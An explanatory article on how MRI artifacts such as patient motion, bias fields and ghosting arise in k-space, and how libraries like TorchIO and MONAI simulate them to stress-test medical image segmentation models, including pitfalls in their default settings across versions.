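# Simulated MRI artifacts as tests of medical image models: motion, bias field and undersampling

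## How a scanner forms an image and how artifacts arise

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) makes images of the inside of the body from radio signals that hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water and fat, give off inside a strong magnet. It shows soft tissue well and uses no ionizing radiation, but a scan takes minutes, and many things can go wrong during it. An artifact is a feature of the image that has no counterpart in the body, such as the blurred or repeated outlines that appear when a patient moves.

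Artifacts cause problems for software as well as for people. Hospitals and research groups use neural networks to outline organs and tumors on MRI scans or to flag signs of disease. One way to test how artifacts affect such a network is to take a clean scan, simulate the effects of a moving patient or a receiver with uneven sensitivity, and run the network again on the altered scan. The simulation has to follow the way a scanner turns radio signals into an image.

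### From radio signals to an image

Inside the magnet, hydrogen nuclei rotate at a rate proportional to the local magnetic field, about 64 million turns per second in a common 1.5-tesla scanner. A short radio pulse tips them so that a receiver coil can pick up their combined signal, the echo. If every nucleus rotated at the same rate, the echo would be a single total for the whole body. The scanner therefore uses gradient coils to make the field increase slightly and steadily along one axis.

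*Cardiovascular magnetic resonance physics for clinicians* (Ridgway, 2010) breaks the procedure into three steps. The scanner first switches on a gradient during the radio pulse, so that only nuclei in a thin slice, where the rotation rate matches the pulse's frequency, respond. It then briefly applies a second gradient along one side of the slice. Nuclei at one end rotate faster than those at the other, and when the gradient goes off they all return to the same rate but keep the phase differences they have built up. This step is called phase encoding because the phase now depends on position. Finally, the scanner records the echo while a third gradient is on along the other side of the slice, which makes the signal's frequency depend on position along that side.

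A single echo is enough to separate the signal's frequencies but not its phases, so the scanner repeats the three steps many times with a slightly different phase-encoding gradient each time. It stores each echo as one line of a grid called k-space. The image axis resolved by these repetitions is the phase-encoding direction.

The positions in k-space are spatial frequencies. Picture a pattern of light and dark stripes laid across the slice. Each sample in k-space records how strongly one such pattern is present and how far its stripes are shifted, two quantities that together make one complex number. An inverse Fourier transform adds all the patterns back together, and the sum is the image. For a grid of Nx by Ny samples S:

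image(x, y) = (1 / NxNy) · Σ S(kx, ky) · exp[2πi(kx·x/Nx + ky·y/Ny)]

The result is still complex-valued. Scanners normally discard the phase and keep only the size of each value, which gives the magnitude image that a radiologist sees.

Samples near the center of k-space represent broad stripes, which carry contrast and coarse shape, while samples near the edge represent fine stripes, which carry borders and detail. Moratal, Vallés-Luch and colleagues (2008), in *k-Space tutorial*, built a teaching program that shows this on a heart scan. Deleting the outer part of k-space kept the contrast but blurred the contours, and deleting the center left only outlines. Keeping the central 80% of the lines usually makes no noticeable difference, whereas keeping 30% loses many of the edges.

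### Why one bad line spoils the whole picture

The two directions of k-space are sampled on very different timescales. Neighboring samples within a line are microseconds apart, according to Moratal and colleagues. Neighboring lines are a full repetition time apart, which is the interval between one radio pulse and the next. The scan's length is the repetition time multiplied by the number of lines, so with a repetition time of half a second and 256 lines, the last line is collected a little over two minutes after the first. Faster methods collect several lines per pulse, which shortens the wait but does not eliminate it. A patient is therefore much more likely to move between lines than while a single line is being read.

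Suppose that one line, number k, is wrong and all the others are right. The Fourier transform is a sum, so the error in the image is simply the transform of the error in that line:

error(x, y) = g(x) · exp(2πi·k·y/Ny) / Ny

Here y runs along the phase-encoding direction, and g depends only on the position perpendicular to it. The exponential has magnitude one everywhere, so the error has the same magnitude throughout each column, even in the empty air around the head. Motion artifacts therefore spread along the phase-encoding direction. A faulty line near the center of k-space usually degrades the image more than one near the edge, because the echo is strongest where the phase-encoding gradient is close to zero.

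A single bad sample in k-space can affect the whole image, whereas a faulty pixel in a finished image changes only that point. When Moratal and colleagues simulated an electrical spike at one point of k-space, stripes appeared across the entire picture.

### Movement, uneven signal and missing lines

When a patient shifts position partway through a scan, the k-space lines recorded before and after the shift describe the body in two different places. A pure sideways shift changes the phase of each sample but not its strength, while a rotation turns the whole k-space pattern too. The reconstruction combines the lines as though they matched. Periodic movement such as breathing produces ghosting (faint, displaced copies of the anatomy along the phase-encoding direction), while irregular movement produces something closer to diffuse noise (Safari, Eidex and colleagues, 2025, *Systematic Review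 and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction*). Even small movements can cause artifacts. *Are Movement Artifacts in Magnetic Resonance Imaging a Real Problem?* (Havsteen, Ohlhues and colleagues, 2017) puts the spontaneous head movement of healthy, cooperative adults at up to a millimeter, about the width of one voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel) in an ordinary 3-tesla brain scan. The diaphragm travels several centimeters with each breath. Software simulates head movement by assembling one k-space from segments that belong to different head positions.

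Brightness can also vary smoothly across an image for reasons unrelated to tissue, an artifact called the bias field. *MRI Segmentation of the Human Brain* (Despotović, Goossens and Philips, 2015) attributes it to unevenness in the magnetic field, to receiver coils that pick up some regions more strongly than others, and to the interaction between the field and the body. In the usual model, recorded brightness equals true brightness times a factor that changes slowly from place to place. If the factor falls from 1.1 at the front of the head to 0.8 at the back, white matter with a true value of 100 reads 80 at the back, while gray matter with a true value of 80 reads 88 at the front, and a program that sorts tissue by brightness gets both wrong. The effect is nearly invisible at 0.5 tesla but causes problems at 1.5 tesla and above. According to Despotović and colleagues, trained readers can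 work with a variation of 10–30%, but brightness-based algorithms perform much worse.

When lines of k-space are missing, the scanner has usually skipped them deliberately to shorten the scan, because scan time is proportional to the number of lines. This is called undersampling. Its effect depends on which lines the scanner skips. Skipping the outer lines blurs the image. Skipping every second line doubles the spacing in k-space and halves the field of view, so any part of the body that no longer fits folds back over the rest. This overlap of displaced copies is called aliasing. Clinical scanners routinely skip lines and fill them in using signals from several receiver coils, a method called parallel imaging.

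### How often patients move

Of these faults, movement has had the most attention in clinical surveys, though there are few such surveys. The radiologist Jalal Andre and colleagues at the University of Washington reviewed a week of clinical exams and found significant motion artifacts in 7.5% of outpatient exams and 29.4% of inpatient and emergency exams, according to *Your Donations in Action*, a profile from the Radiological Society of North America. In 19.8% of exams, staff had to repeat at least one sequence (one of the image series that make up an exam). The sample was 192 exams on three scanners in April 2014, and Andre called the study small in AuntMinnie's trade-press article *Repeat MRI scans due to patient motion mean lost revenue*. The group later searched scanner log files covering 142,668 sequences and counted 12.3% as repeats. Sequences can be repeated for reasons other than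 patient motion, so that number is at best a rough guide.

In *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI*, Krag, Müller and colleagues (2025) found motion artifacts in 57 of 775 scans (7.4%) of people with suspected stroke at a Danish hospital. None of these people were outpatients, so the expected rate, based on Andre's figures, was much nearer 29%. Part of the gap is probably due to definition, because Krag and colleagues counted a scan only when both of its readers noted motion. Individually, their five readers reported motion in 11% to 25% of scans, and agreement between readers was only fair. An estimate of roughly 7% to 30% of exams, depending on the patients and the readers, seems about as precise as the evidence allows.

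Krag and colleagues also ran a commercial deep learning tool on the same scans. Its accuracy at detecting bleeding was 88% on scans without motion artifacts and 67% on scans with them, while the accuracy of the radiologists' reports fell from nearly 100% to 93%. Almost all of the tool's errors on the motion-affected scans were false alarms. It flagged bleeding in 18 of the 54 patients who had none. For blocked vessels and tumors, the drop was small and not statistically significant. The patients who moved were on average eleven years older than the rest and more than twice as likely to have a weak or paralyzed limb, so some of the lost accuracy may come from these differences and not from the motion.

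### Scoring a segmentation model

Much of the work on simulated artifacts concerns segmentation, in which a model labels every voxel in a scan. In a brain scan, the labels might be gray matter, white matter and cerebrospinal fluid, or tumor and everything else. Doctors and researchers use the labels to measure the volume of a structure, follow a lesion over time or plan an operation.

To score the model, researchers compare its labels with a reference segmentation, typically one that an expert drew or corrected by hand. The most common yardstick in medical imaging, according to *An automatic multi-tissue human fetal brain segmentation benchmark*, is the Dice score:

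Dice = 2 × (voxels that both marked) / (voxels the expert marked + voxels the model marked)

If the expert marks 100 voxels as tumor, the model marks 80, and 72 voxels are marked by both, the Dice score is 2 × 72 / (100 + 80) = 0.80. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect agreement.

The Dice score depends heavily on the size of the structure. A model whose only mistake is to miss 20 voxels scores 0.99 if the structure has 1,000 voxels and 0.67 if it has 40. *Decision Support System for Liver Lesion Segmentation* notes that overlooking a small lesion barely lowers the score if the same scan contains several large ones, but results in a score of 0 if the small lesion is the only one. So when an artifact lowers the average Dice score by a few hundredths, the cause may be slightly ragged borders everywhere or a few missed small lesions.

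### Why test a model that already does well

Developers normally test a model on held-out scans, which come from the same collection as the training scans but were not used in training. *AI in motion* (Westfechtel, Kußmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that this collection is often carefully curated, with consistent image quality and few artifacts. A high Dice score on held-out scans therefore shows that the model works on scans of similar quality.

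Training can also produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data, and nothing in the usual procedure favors the one that relies on the right features. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) identified this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In medical imaging and several other fields, they trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes things like the network's starting weights. The models in a set performed equally well on held-out data but diverged on stress tests, which the paper defines as evaluations on specifically designed inputs. A stress test result therefore applies to the particular trained model, and a second training run of the same network on the same scans could produce a more or less robust model.

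A stress test of an MRI model measures its performance on deliberately degraded scans. Simulation suits this well because the clean and degraded scans show the same patient, so a difference in age or illness cannot explain a difference in score, as it could in the Danish comparison. The experimenter can also increase the artifact's strength step by step. Since the artifact alters the image and not the anatomy, the expert's original outline can still serve as the reference, provided the simulation does not displace the head. The drawback is that a model might react differently to a real artifact.

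Researchers rarely write these simulations from scratch. TorchIO (Pérez-García, Sparks and Ourselin, 2021) is an open-source Python library designed mainly for preparing and varying training images. It includes functions that add motion, ghosting, spikes and bias fields to a clean scan. These functions also work inside MONAI, a broader open-source framework that supplies networks and training workflows for medical imaging.

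## Simulating movement in k-space

TorchIO's motion function follows a method from *MRI k-Space Motion Artefact Augmentation* (Shaw, Sudre and colleagues, 2019), which the same group described more fully in *A k-Space Model of Movement Artefacts* (2019). The method needs only one clean scan. It moves the head in software, computes the k-space for each position, and takes from each only the lines the scanner would have recorded while the head was in that position.

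### Assembling the composite k-space

The program first draws a random sequence of rigid movements, in which the head turns and shifts but keeps its shape. Each movement has up to 30° of rotation and 10 mm of translation on each of the three axes. Most movements are small, and each begins where the last one ended. The program also picks a random time for each movement. Since the scanner fills k-space in a fixed order, each time corresponds to a place in k-space. The movement times therefore divide k-space into segments, one for each position of the head.

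For each position, the program rotates and shifts the clean scan and finds the brightness of the new voxels by interpolation. It always goes back to the original scan to do this, because interpolation introduces small errors that would build up if each copy came from the one before. A Fourier transform turns every moved copy into a complete k-space. The program keeps one segment of each, joins the segments into a composite k-space, applies the inverse Fourier transform F⁻¹ and takes the magnitude. With I₁, I₂ and so on for the moved copies, and M₁, M₂ and so on for masks that equal one inside a segment and zero outside it:

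composite = M₁ · F(I₁) + M₂ · F(I₂) + …

artifact image = |F⁻¹(composite)|

Every line in the composite is a plausible measurement of a head in some position, apart from the effects of the receiver coils and the signal phase, which the clean image no longer contains. The artifact comes entirely from the mismatch between segments. For a volume of about 256 voxels a side, the procedure took Shaw and colleagues roughly 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, mostly for the interpolation and the Fourier transforms.

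A further step, which they call demeaning, keeps the head aligned with the expert's outline. If the head spends most of the scan 8 mm from where it started, the finished image shows it about 8 mm away, and the reference segmentation no longer fits. So before moving anything, the program computes an average head position and subtracts it from the sequence. The average gives more weight to positions that the head held while the scanner was near the center of k-space, since those lines largely determine where the head appears. Suppose the head is at 0 mm for segments with 90% of the weight and at 10 mm for the rest. The average is 1 mm, so after demeaning the two positions are −1 mm and 9 mm. (Rotations are more awkward, because the mean of two rotation matrices is generally not a rotation. The program averages the logarithms of the matrices and converts the result back.)

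Demeaning does not work in every case. Shaw and colleagues give the example of a head that spends half the scan in one position and half in another, which has no single correct outline. A low Dice score on such an image may be due as much to the reference as to the model.

The artifact's appearance depends on when the head moves and how far. According to Shaw and colleagues, movement when the scanner is sampling near the center of k-space tends to cause ghosting, while movement when it is sampling near the edge often causes ringing, which appears as ripples alongside sharp borders. Most real motion artifacts are milder, with slight blurring caused by small movements throughout the scan.

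The random movements only roughly resemble human ones. People nod when they swallow, and choosing the axis uniformly does not capture that (one group has since modified TorchIO's function to imitate nodding). The model also leaves out non-rigid motion, such as a moving jaw. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

### What a shift or a rotation does to k-space

For a pure shift, the interpolation is unnecessary. If the head moves by Δx and Δy voxels, its new k-space is

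S_moved(kx, ky) = S(kx, ky) · exp[−2πi(kx·Δx/Nx + ky·Δy/Ny)]

where kx and ky count from the center. This is the shift theorem. It follows from the inverse Fourier transform: replacing x with x − Δx and y with y − Δy in each stripe pattern pulls out exactly this factor. The phase change grows in proportion to the distance from the center.

In a scan with 180 lines, a shift of 2 voxels along the phase-encoding direction changes the phase by 360° × 2/180, or 4°, per line from the center of k-space. The central line does not change. Ten lines out, the phase change is 40°, and the difference between the moved and unmoved line is 68% as large as the line itself. Forty-five lines out, the change reaches 180° and the moved line is the exact negative of the unmoved one. If every line had its phase change, the result would be a perfect image of the head shifted by two voxels, so an artifact appears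 only when some lines have the phase change and others do not.

Rotating an image about its center rotates k-space about its own center by the same angle. If the head is turned by 5°, each line the scanner records is therefore a slanted line through the original k-space. On a square grid, the slanted line is off by almost eight rows at 90 samples from the center. Its points fall between the original samples, and interpolating them is error-prone because k-space changes abruptly from one sample to the next. Rotating the image before taking its Fourier transform avoids this problem.

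Many simulators change only the phases. Safari and colleagues give a general form that adds a phase error of ky·Δ to randomly selected lines, but only those farther than k₀ from the center, where Δ sets the strength of the error. For breathing or a beating heart, the phase error becomes ky·Δ·sin(α·ky + β), where α sets the rate of the cycle and β its starting point. Like demeaning, leaving the center unchanged holds the head in place, but it also omits the damage that movement does there.

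### A phase error on every second line

The simplest periodic error can be worked out exactly. Suppose that every odd line of k-space has an extra phase φ and every even line is correct. The multiplier is then 1 on even lines and exp(iφ) on odd ones, which is the same as

(1 + exp(iφ))/2 + (−1)^ky · (1 − exp(iφ))/2

The first term is a constant, so it reproduces the image at reduced strength, with magnitude |cos(φ/2)|. The second term contains the alternating sign (−1)^ky, which, by the shift theorem, displaces the image by half the field of view. This produces a ghost with magnitude |sin(φ/2)|.

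| Phase error φ | Weight of the image | Weight of the ghost |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 |

At 60°, tissue with a brightness of 100 appears with a brightness of 87 in its proper place and 50 half a field of view away, if both places are otherwise empty. Where the ghost overlaps other tissue, the two signals are a quarter-turn out of phase, so their combined magnitude is the square root of the sum of their squares. A voxel with a true value of 100 under the ghost of a voxel with a value of 80 therefore appears with a value of √(86.6² + 40²), or about 95. This makes ghosts much easier to see in the air around the head than inside it, and a reader who judges an image by its background may overestimate the change in the brain.

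Desai, Gunel and colleagues (2021) use this kind of error in *VORTEX* to train networks that reconstruct images from undersampled scans. They draw one random phase for the odd lines and another for the even ones, each between −180°·α and +180°·α, where α is 0.2 for light motion and 0.4 for heavy. They based the range on a radiologist's inspection of clinical scans. Only the difference between the two phases affects a magnitude image. At the heavy setting, this difference averages 48°, which gives a ghost with a weight of 0.41 in a fully sampled scan, but it can be anything from zero to 144°. A "heavy" scan may therefore have no artifact or a ghost three times as strong as the image. Anyone using α as a severity level would need to average over many draws or fix the two phases by hand.

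Desai and colleagues describe the error as a translation, reasoning that scanners often collect k-space in several bursts and that the patient may move between them. This does not quite fit the shift theorem, because translation gives a line a phase that grows with its distance from the center, and their simulation applies the same phase to every odd line. If alternate lines were truly displaced, the central lines would barely change, so the ghost would consist mostly of edges. A constant phase instead produces a full copy of the anatomy. Both are useful tests, but a model could respond to them quite differently.

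### A new position for every line

In *FRNET*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) went to the opposite extreme and gave each line its own random displacement. Their network separates the brain from the skull and scalp in scans of infants and toddlers. To make it more robust to poor images, they multiplied each line by exp(i·ky·σy + i·kz·σz), where ky and kz are the line's coordinates along the two slow directions of a three-dimensional scan, and σy and σz are the displacements. They drew the displacements from a Gaussian distribution and made two corrupted copies of each training scan, one with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the other with 1.0.

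This method applies the shift theorem as if the head jumped to an unrelated position before every line. Averaged over many draws, the random phases weaken a line at distance k from the centre of k-space by a factor of exp(−k²s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the shifts, just as a Gaussian blur of width s would. The rest of each line's signal has a random phase and becomes a noise-like haze. The result is therefore close to ordinary blur plus noise, and it lacks the distinct ghosts and doubled outlines that appear when a head stays in one position for many lines and then moves to another. The method also leaves out rotation. Its advantage is speed, since it needs only one Fourier transform in each direction and no interpolation.

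### Lines from the wrong heartbeat

The heart deforms as it beats, so a rigid model cannot simulate its motion, but cardiac scans offer another way to do so. A cine scan (a short film of one heartbeat) takes longer than one beat to collect, so the scanner spreads the k-space of each frame over several beats and uses an electrocardiogram to identify the phase of the cardiac cycle. If it identifies the wrong phase, an error called mistriggering, it puts lines from one phase in the frame of another.

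In *Automatic CNN-based detection of cardiac MR motion artefacts using k-space data augmentation*, Oksuz, Ruijsink and colleagues (2019) imitate this directly. They Fourier transform all 50 frames of a clean film and replace one in every z lines of a frame with the corresponding line from another, randomly chosen frame. A smaller z replaces more lines and makes the artifact worse. The replacement lines come from the same patient's heart at another moment, so the deformation is real and needs no model, but brain scans don't contain spare frames to draw from.

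They simulate breathing by shifting each frame rigidly back and forth in a sine wave, with, for example, four breaths over the 256 lines of a scan. Each line is taken from the frame's position at that moment in the scan. As a generalization of the result for alternate lines, an error that repeats every P lines places ghosts at multiples of N/P voxels, where N is the number of lines. Here P is 64, so the ghosts are only 4 voxels apart, or about 7 mm at the study's resolution of 1.8 mm. They therefore overlap and look like a thickened or blurred heart wall. Faster breathing relative to the scan would move them farther apart.

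Oksuz and colleagues needed the simulation because real examples were scarce. Of the 3,510 people in their sample from UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers, only 150 had scans with motion artifacts, among them 57 with mistriggering and 46 with breathing artifacts. They wanted to train a network to recognize bad scans, but the same exchange of lines would work equally well for stress testing a network that outlines the heart.

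### Tracing TorchIO 1.x through 180 lines

TorchIO's function, called RandomMotion in version 1, differs from the published method in ways that are visible only in the code. By default it simulates two movements, each with a rotation between −10° and 10° and a translation between −10 and 10 mm on every axis, according to TorchIO's *RandomMotion* page. All values in these ranges are equally likely, whereas Shaw and colleagues made large movements rare. A default translation displaces the head by 9.6 mm on average, about ten times the spontaneous movement of a healthy, cooperative adult.

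If a scan has 180 lines along the axis that the function divides, two movements would split it into three equal segments, with cuts at lines 60 and 120. The TorchIO source code then shifts each cut at random by up to a tenth of the scan, or 18 lines, so the first falls between lines 42 and 78 and the second between lines 102 and 138.

In chronological order, the unmoved head would come first and the two moved ones after it. The center of k-space, at line 90, would then come from a moved head, and the whole image would shift away from its labels. The code prevents this by swapping two of the segments, so that the unmoved image fills the middle one. With the cuts at their average positions, the result is:

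| Lines | Source |
|---|---|
| 0–59 | Head after the first random movement |
| 60–119 | Original, unmoved head |
| 120–179 | Head after the second random movement |

The two movements are independent, and both start from the original position. The swap serves the same purpose as demeaning in a single line of code, and is stricter because the center always comes from the original image. However, it restricts the range of artifacts. With default settings and 180 lines, no cut can come closer than 12 lines to the center, so the function cannot simulate a patient moving just as the scanner measures the strongest signals.

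The middle 60 lines amount to a picture of the unmoved head at a third of the original resolution along this axis, so with 1 mm voxels they show detail down to about 3 mm. Finer detail comes from the other two segments. Shaw and colleagues take the magnitude of the final image, but TorchIO takes its real part (the component without the imaginary unit i), which is the same as averaging each sample of k-space with the mirror image of the sample on the opposite side of the center. In TorchIO, the outer lines on each side therefore become an even mix of the two moved heads. If the first movement was 6 mm up and the second 4 mm down, the image shows roughly a soft but correctly placed head with two sets of fine outlines at half strength, one 6 mm too high and the other 4 mm too low.

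The random cuts strongly affect severity. The unmoved segment can be from 24 to 96 lines wide, giving a resolution of 7.5 mm at worst and 1.9 mm at best, so two scans with identical movements can look very different. A stress test that defines severity only by degrees and millimeters doesn't control this variation, although it will average out over many scans. Version 1 also has a deterministic counterpart, Motion, which accepts exact rotations, translations and times, so the tester can keep the cuts fixed. Adding movements makes the artifact worse in part because it narrows the unmoved segment at the center of k-space. With ten movements, only about 16 of the 180 lines come from the unmoved head.

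The function always divides k-space along the last axis of the stored array, whatever the real phase-encoding direction was. In a brain scan with its axes in the common order of left to right, back to front and bottom to top, the last axis runs from bottom to top. If the machine collected the scan slice by slice, the last axis often runs across the slices. The scanner excites each slice separately, so such a scan has no k-space lines in that direction, and the simulated artifact spreads in a direction where a real one could not. Reordering the axes beforehand solves this.

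The other detail is the pivot of the rotation, which the code appears to lose. It sets the pivot to the middle of the image, but then copies only the rotation and the translation into the transform it applies. The head would then turn about the origin of the scan's coordinate system. In files straight from a scanner, the origin usually lies in or near the head, so this makes little difference. But if a user passes TorchIO a bare array, the default coordinate system has its origin at a corner. A 10° turn about one axis then moves the middle of a cube 180 voxels wide by about 22 voxels, more than twice the limit on translation. The center of k-space still comes from the unmoved head, but the fine outlines land far from where the settings should put them.

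### What changed in TorchIO 2.0

Version 2 of TorchIO drops "Random" from the names of its transforms, and the *Motion* page describes the new function. The default numbers are still 10 for rotation, 10 for translation and two movements, but the function now divides k-space along a randomly chosen axis and measures translation in voxels.

The change of unit makes no difference for a scan with 1 mm cubic voxels. If the voxels are 1 × 1 mm within the slice and the slices are 3 mm thick, it triples the maximum shift across the slices, from 10 mm in version 1 to 30 mm, or ten slices, in version 2. In a 50-slice scan, that is a fifth of the distance covered. The maximum shift within the slice stays at 10 mm. For a high-resolution scan with 0.5 mm voxels, the maximum falls to 5 mm.

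This matters most for data from several hospitals, where slice thickness varies. With one fixed setting, thick-slice scans receive larger movements than thin-slice scans, so a model may appear less robust on one hospital's images only because the test was harder. Changing the setting does not solve this, because a single range applies to all three axes. Limiting the translation to 3.3 voxels restores the 10 mm across the slices but reduces movement within them to 3.3 mm. It is cleaner to convert all scans to the same cubic voxels first, using the resampling transform in Pérez-García and colleagues' library.

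Choosing the axis at random removes version 1's dependence on how the file stores its data, but it makes some of the artifacts unrealistic. In a three-dimensional scan, one of the three axes is the readout direction, along which the scanner records a whole line within milliseconds. About a third of the simulated artifacts will spread along this axis, which real motion artifacts hardly ever do.

The documented procedure also does not specify which part of k-space stays unmoved. The function draws two movements for three segments, so presumably one segment comes from the original image. If that is still the middle segment, the labels stay aligned with the image. If it is an outer one, the head in the finished image will be displaced relative to the labels, and the Dice score will fall even for a model that outlines the head perfectly. A quick check is to corrupt a scan with a large translation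 and overlay the original labels.

These changes are easy to miss when updating old code. TorchIO's *Migrating from v1 to v2* is meant to cover "every breaking change" and lists the new name, but it omits the switch from millimeters to voxels. It also says that a single number now gives a fixed effect and a pair of numbers a random one, whereas the page for Motion says that a single number d still means a random value between −d and d. Writing out the pair, as in (−10, 10), avoids the ambiguity. In published results, the description "TorchIO motion with default settings" is incomplete without the version number and the voxel size.

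### Ghosting by removing lines

TorchIO has a separate transform that simulates ghosting without simulating movement. According to Pérez-García and colleagues, it removes every nth plane of k-space (the 3D equivalent of a line) along one direction and leaves the center intact. The defaults in version 1, listed on TorchIO's *Augmentation* page, are a random n between 4 and 10, a random axis, and an intensity between 0.5 and 1, which controls the strength of the ghosts.

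This works for the same reason as with alternate lines: any error that repeats every n lines produces copies displaced in steps of 1/n of the field of view. If the planes are removed completely and we ignore the protected center, the image keeps a weight of 1 − 1/n and each ghost has a weight of 1/n. For n = 4, the image has a weight of 0.75 and the three ghosts, spaced a quarter of the field of view apart, have weights of 0.25 each. A fourth copy coincides with the image and accounts for its loss of strength. For n = 10, the image has a weight of 0.9 and the nine ghosts have only 0.1 each. More ghosts therefore mean a weaker artifact, because the transform removes fewer planes. This makes the number of ghosts a poor severity scale, and the intensity setting is a better one.

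The ghosts also depend on how much of the center of k-space the transform restores. By default it restores only the central plane, so the ghosts are nearly complete copies of the anatomy. A larger restore setting preserves a wider band, which removes the coarse shapes from the ghosts and leaves mainly their outlines.

Real breathing produces ghosts only of tissue that moves, because tissue that stays still contributes consistently to every line of k-space. In an abdominal scan, the ghosts come mainly from the bright layer of fat at the front of the belly, while the spine hardly contributes. TorchIO's transform instead copies everything in the image equally. It is reasonable for testing whether faint repeated structures mislead a model, but less so for predicting where in the body the errors would occur.

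Version 2 keeps the method but sets the default intensity to zero. According to the TorchIO documentation, the transform does nothing at that setting except issue a warning. An old script that only replaces RandomGhosting() with Ghosting() will run without failing but return clean scans, so a model stress-tested on them would appear perfectly robust to ghosting.

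## Simulating uneven signal strength

A bias field is easier to simulate than motion because it needs no Fourier transform. The program only multiplies the finished image by a smooth set of factors. Choosing these factors is the hard part. They differ greatly between common tools, and some default fields are much stronger than those in ordinary clinical scans.

### Where the unevenness comes from

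A scanner transmits radio pulses and receives echoes, and both steps are uneven. Webb, Shchelokova and colleagues (2022) explain in *Novel materials in magnetic resonance imaging* that most clinical scans use an array of wire loops as receivers. Each loop is most sensitive to nearby tissue. Along the axis of a circular loop of radius R, the sensitivity at distance d is proportional to R²/(R² + d²)^(3/2) if the frequency is low enough to ignore wave effects. For a loop of radius 5 cm, tissue 2 cm away gives about nine times as much signal as tissue 10 cm away. Placing loops on all sides of the head reduces this difference, but the rim of the brain usually remains brighter than the middle unless the scanner's software corrects it.

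Transmission is uneven because radio waves are shorter inside the body than in air. Their wavelength is roughly c/(f·√ε), where c is the speed of light, f the scanner's frequency and ε the tissue's relative permittivity (a measure of how it responds to an electric field). With an ε of 60, typical of soft tissue, the wavelength is about 60 cm at 1.5 tesla, 30 cm at 3 tesla and 13 cm at 7 tesla. When the wavelength is close to the width of the body part, waves reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. Webb and colleagues show 7-tesla simulations in which the pulse is strong at the center of the brain and weak around the temporal lobes.

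This is the main reason bias fields grow with field strength. Patient size matters too. *Modular Metamaterials for Adaptable MRI Signal Control* simulated one head at 90% and 110% of its original size in a 7-tesla scanner, and the weakest transmit field in the displayed brain slice was about five times weaker in the larger head. Low-field scanners avoid most wave effects but still have uneven receivers. *Impact of bias field correction on 0.35 T pelvic MR images* treats correction as a necessary first step at 0.35 tesla, less than a quarter of the usual 1.5 tesla.

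### A smooth factor plus noise

With a noise term, the multiplicative model is, as *Brain MR Image Enhancement for Tumor Segmentation Using 3D U-Net* gives it,

v(x) = u(x) · f(x) + n(x)

where v is the recorded image, u the true one, f the bias field and n the noise. Without the noise, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log v = log u + log f. Most generators therefore create a smooth random log field and take its exponential, which also ensures that no factor is zero or negative.

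If the log field has a single linear term, 0.5·x, where x runs from −1 at one edge of the image to 1 at the other, the factor is exp(−0.5), or 0.61, at the first edge and exp(0.5), or 1.65, at the second. The same tissue is then 2.7 times as bright at the second edge as at the first.

The simulation is too easy in one respect, which is how it handles noise. In the model, noise is added after the field, so dark regions have less signal but the same noise. The software instead multiplies a finished image, which scales the signal and noise together. Suppose that tissue has a value of 100 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. At the dark edge, a real field would reduce the signal-to-noise ratio from 20 to 12, but the simulated field leaves it at 20.

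### Polynomials and random grids

Version 1 of TorchIO uses a polynomial in all three coordinates:

f(x, y, z) = exp( Σ c_ijk · xⁱ · yʲ · zᵏ ), with i + j + k ≤ 3

According to TorchIO's *RandomBiasField* page, the method comes from a 1999 paper on classifying brain tissue, and the default coefficient is 0.5. The TorchIO source code uses this value as a limit, drawing each of the 20 coefficients at random between −0.5 and 0.5. One of them is the constant term, which only makes the whole image brighter or darker.

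MONAI's RandBiasField also takes the exponential of a third-degree polynomial with 20 coefficients, but it builds the polynomial from Legendre polynomials (1, x, (3x² − 1)/2 and so on) and draws the coefficients between 0 and 0.1. Because no coefficient is negative and every Legendre polynomial peaks at x = 1, the field is always brightest in the same corner of the array. A test could therefore miss a model's poor performance on images with a dark left side. Setting the range to (−0.1, 0.1) solves this. By default, the function changes each image with a probability of only 0.1, which is sensible for training, but a stress test needs a probability of 1.

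Version 2 of TorchIO replaces the polynomial with a small grid of random numbers. According to TorchIO's *BiasField* page, it draws the numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolation and takes the exponential. The approach comes from SynthSeg, a brain segmentation network. Old scripts work once the transform is renamed, but they produce a different kind of bias field, and TorchIO's migration guide lists only the new name.

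The defaults differ considerably in strength. The table compares opposite ends of a line through the center of the image for the two polynomial generators, and two points of the random grid for TorchIO 2.

| Generator | Typical ratio of brightness | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| TorchIO 1 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| TorchIO 2 | 1.6 | No limit |
| MONAI | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Values in the corners can be far more extreme, though the corners usually contain only air. Both polynomial generators stretch their coordinates across the whole stored array, so the amount of empty space around the head affects how much the signal varies across it. If the head fills only the middle half, the linear term of 0.5 produces a 1.6-fold difference across the head instead of a 2.7-fold one. Cropping the scans tightly therefore makes the test harder.

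TorchIO 2 bases the spacing of its grid on the number of voxels instead. The grid has 2.5% as many points per side as the image, so an image 180 voxels wide gets four or five points across. If the voxels measure 1 mm, the points are roughly 4 cm apart. Resampling the same head to 0.5 mm doubles the number of points per side, and the brightness then changes about twice as fast across the brain.

The two versions also differ for models that take several sequences of the same patient as input. Version 1 draws a new field for each image, while version 2 reuses one random seed, so images of equal size get the same field. The shared field is more realistic, because in a real exam the patient usually stays in the same receiver coil throughout. It is probably also an easier test, because it doesn't change the ratio between two sequences at any point.

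### Bumps near the surface

Wang, Noll and colleagues (2022) imitated receiver coils more directly in *Simulated MRI Artifacts*, a stress test of a brain tumor model. They picked five random points near the edge of the brain and centered a Gaussian bump on each, with a standard deviation of 75 voxels, or about 75 mm. Bumps this wide overlap heavily in a brain less than 20 cm long, so they merge into one or two broad bright regions. By default, the factors that multiply the image's brightness range from 0.75 to 1.25. The strongest setting, 0.6 to 1.4, lowered the model's average Dice score by 0.14 to 0.2, depending on the type of tumor.

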